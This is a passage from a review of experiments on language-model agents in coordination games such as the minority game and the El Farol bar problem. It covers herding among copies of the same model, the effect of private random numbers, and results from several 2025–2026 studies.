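The agents did slightly worse than if the bar had not existed when they had the most information. When they had the least, they did better than in equilibrium but earned less than half as much as agents that decided by tossing a coin. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it described going to the bar as usually the better choice.

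Ilami and Heydari found that agents tended to avoid doing what the agents they observed had just done. This would spread them out if they watched different agents, but if they all watch the same crowd, they all move together. Combined payoffs don't distinguish the loss caused by these swings from the loss caused by going too often.

### Fluctuations among eleven agents

The clearest evidence of herding comes from Chong and colleagues' pilot experiment, because they measured the variance directly. Their eleven agents played a minority game with a memory of three rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All received the same neutral prompt and no information about which models the others used. Winners scored 1 and losers −1.

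For comparison, a coin-tosser among eleven wins with probability 0.377, so the average payoff is −0.246 per round.

| Agents on Pro | Fluctuation ratio | Correlation between Pro agents | Payoff, Pro | Payoff, Flash-Lite | Ratio with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – | – | −0.26 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.89 | – | −0.13 | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.24 | 0.93 |
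| 3 | 0.97 | 0.22 | −0.27 | −0.24 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 1.60 | 0.25 | −0.46 | −0.13 | 1.06 |
| 11 | 2.59 | 0.16 | −0.40 | – | Not tested |

On their own, the Flash-Lite agents fluctuated and scored almost exactly like coin-tossers, and the correlation between their choices was zero. The Pro agents' choices were correlated, so the fluctuations grew as more agents used Pro. The ratios of 1.60 and 2.59 each come from 100 analysed rounds across two runs. With that many rounds, random agents' ratios would have a standard error of 0.14, so both ratios are far above the random level. Differences in the agents' fixed habits cannot explain this.

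Pro agents scored worst when there were six of them. Given the same history, they tended to choose the same side, and when all six did, they were a majority of the eleven agents. The five Flash-Lite agents split between the sides almost at random, so they were more often in the minority and did better than coin-tossers. A single Pro agent may have had an advantage, but its lead of 0.11 over the others has a standard error of 0.13.

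The pilot used only one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs per condition. It also can't separate the effect of using a stronger model from the effect of agents sharing the same model. Chong and colleagues suggest testing a group of agents that share a mid-range model.

Some evidence for an effect of capability comes from simulated financial markets. Ross and So (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found that the actions of language-model traders became more correlated as the models became more capable. Having more of these traders reduced the market's risk if their shared reasoning was accurate, but the correlation was harmful if they shared misinformation.

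### Private random numbers

If agents herd because they react identically to the same history, giving each a different random number might help. Chong and colleagues added a line to each agent's prompt with a random number between 0 and 1 that only that agent could see. The agents were free to use or ignore the number.

With six Pro agents, the correlation between them fell from 0.25 to 0.09 and the fluctuation ratio fell from 1.60 to 1.06, though the 1.06 comes from only 50 rounds. The correlation almost disappeared with two Pro agents but hardly changed with three. Private numbers didn't give the Pro agents a clear advantage in any of these groups.

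The agents seldom used the number as a coin toss. An obvious rule would be to choose A whenever the number is below 0.5. Pro's choices matched this rule 58% of the time and Flash-Lite's 52%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Flash-Lite's ratio of 0.67 is puzzling because Chong and colleagues calculate that following the coin rule would give a ratio of 0.98, almost the random level. Its agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, and their average payoff improved from −0.26 to −0.21. If the improvement is real, the agents' choices must have offset each other in some other way. But the ratio is the lowest of eleven conditions, so it could also be partly due to chance.

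Randomness has a more predictable effect when a program supplies it. If the program replaced half of each agent's choices with coin tosses, the correlation between agents would fall to a quarter of its previous level. With eleven agents and an initial correlation of 0.23, the ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 1.6. Mori and Johnson propose going further by having a language model set the probability of a request and using a random number generator to make each decision.

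Relying on a language model to choose moves at random is risky. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites two studies of rock-paper-scissors in which language models favoured some moves, although the equilibrium strategy is to play all three equally often.

### Copies that must choose differently

One-shot games show how alike two copies of a model are before either has any history to react to. In the main experiment of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), participants named something from a category, such as a city or a colour. The researchers tested 301 people and 16 models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models.

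When rewarded for differing from a partner, two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, and two copies of a model did so 27% of the time. The rate for individual models ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' written reasoning usually showed that they understood the task, since most of it was about finding an obscure answer. But a copy reasoning the same way can easily arrive at the same obscure answer.

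Ballestero and colleagues then asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Copies of the same model agreed only 12% of the time, so they could have done better in the game. Pairing two different models without this instruction reduced agreement further, to 8%. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made a difference of only two percentage points.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of two copies of the same model playing each other with the result of a Nash equilibrium. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and eleven smaller open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Phi families. The agents played a single round without communicating, and each knew that the other ran on the same model. Scores range from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, and a score of 0 means the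 pair did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium.

In a game where both players win by choosing differently, the symmetric equilibrium is to choose at random, so the Nash benchmark is the same as the random baseline. Several models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5. With two options, this means that copies of the same model chose differently less than 25% of the time, compared with 50% for random players.

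GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, scored at least 0.86. Two copies that receive identical instructions and choose independently cannot average above 0, however well they reason. If each copy chooses option i with probability xᵢ, they choose the same option with probability Σxᵢ². With k options, this sum is at least 1/k, the probability of a match under random choice, which corresponds to a score of 0. Something must therefore have distinguished the two players. Sinishaw and colleagues queried the copies as Players 1 and 2, which would be enough if the model could see its number, but they also write that no player number was available to break the tie.

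Good results in pairs didn't carry over to larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the open models in games between teams of two or three agents, leaving out the two commercial models because of the cost. One of these was a congestion game, in which everyone loses as the load on a shared resource grows. With two options, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored about 0.5 in the congestion game, but most of the others scored below the Nash level. With three options, no model was clearly above that level.

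Over repeated play, copies can diverge and settle into different roles, as many human players did, but language models seem slower to settle. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports that people changed their choices less and less during a group game, especially in larger groups. The models often switched in nearly every round at first and still switched far more than people at the end. Additional training reduced this switching.

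### Agents that can talk

In most of these experiments, the agents could not communicate. An exception is *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), which placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay, and could send a message to others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more agents were inside. The prompt gave the agents no goal.

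In all ten runs, attendance rose and then tended to settle slightly above the threshold, which Takata and colleagues compare to people accepting a result that is good enough. They don't use a random baseline. The bar covers 4% of the grid, so agents scattered at random would average only 0.8 agents in the bar. Exceeding that figure by a large margin mainly shows that GPT-4o agents head for the bar. A better baseline would be agents who enter and leave at the same average rates as the GPT-4o agents but don't react to crowding.

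The agents inside the bar did react to crowding. They chose to stay put 76% of the time when it was comfortable and 42% when it was crowded, which would push attendance back down. The agents outside moved less when the bar was crowded, but they received no direct information about crowding. The bar filled up late in the runs, so the agents still outside may have been the ones who preferred to stay there.

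One agent repeatedly left the crowded bar and said it was making room for others. This is closer to cooperation in the ordinary sense than anything in the other experiments' attendance figures. However, the agents had no payoffs, so it is unclear whether this one gave anything up by leaving.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied a game in which agents share a network's resources. The agents tended to cooperate instead of converging to the Nash equilibrium when their prompts covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum. Yao and colleagues caution that this result depends on the prompt and the model.
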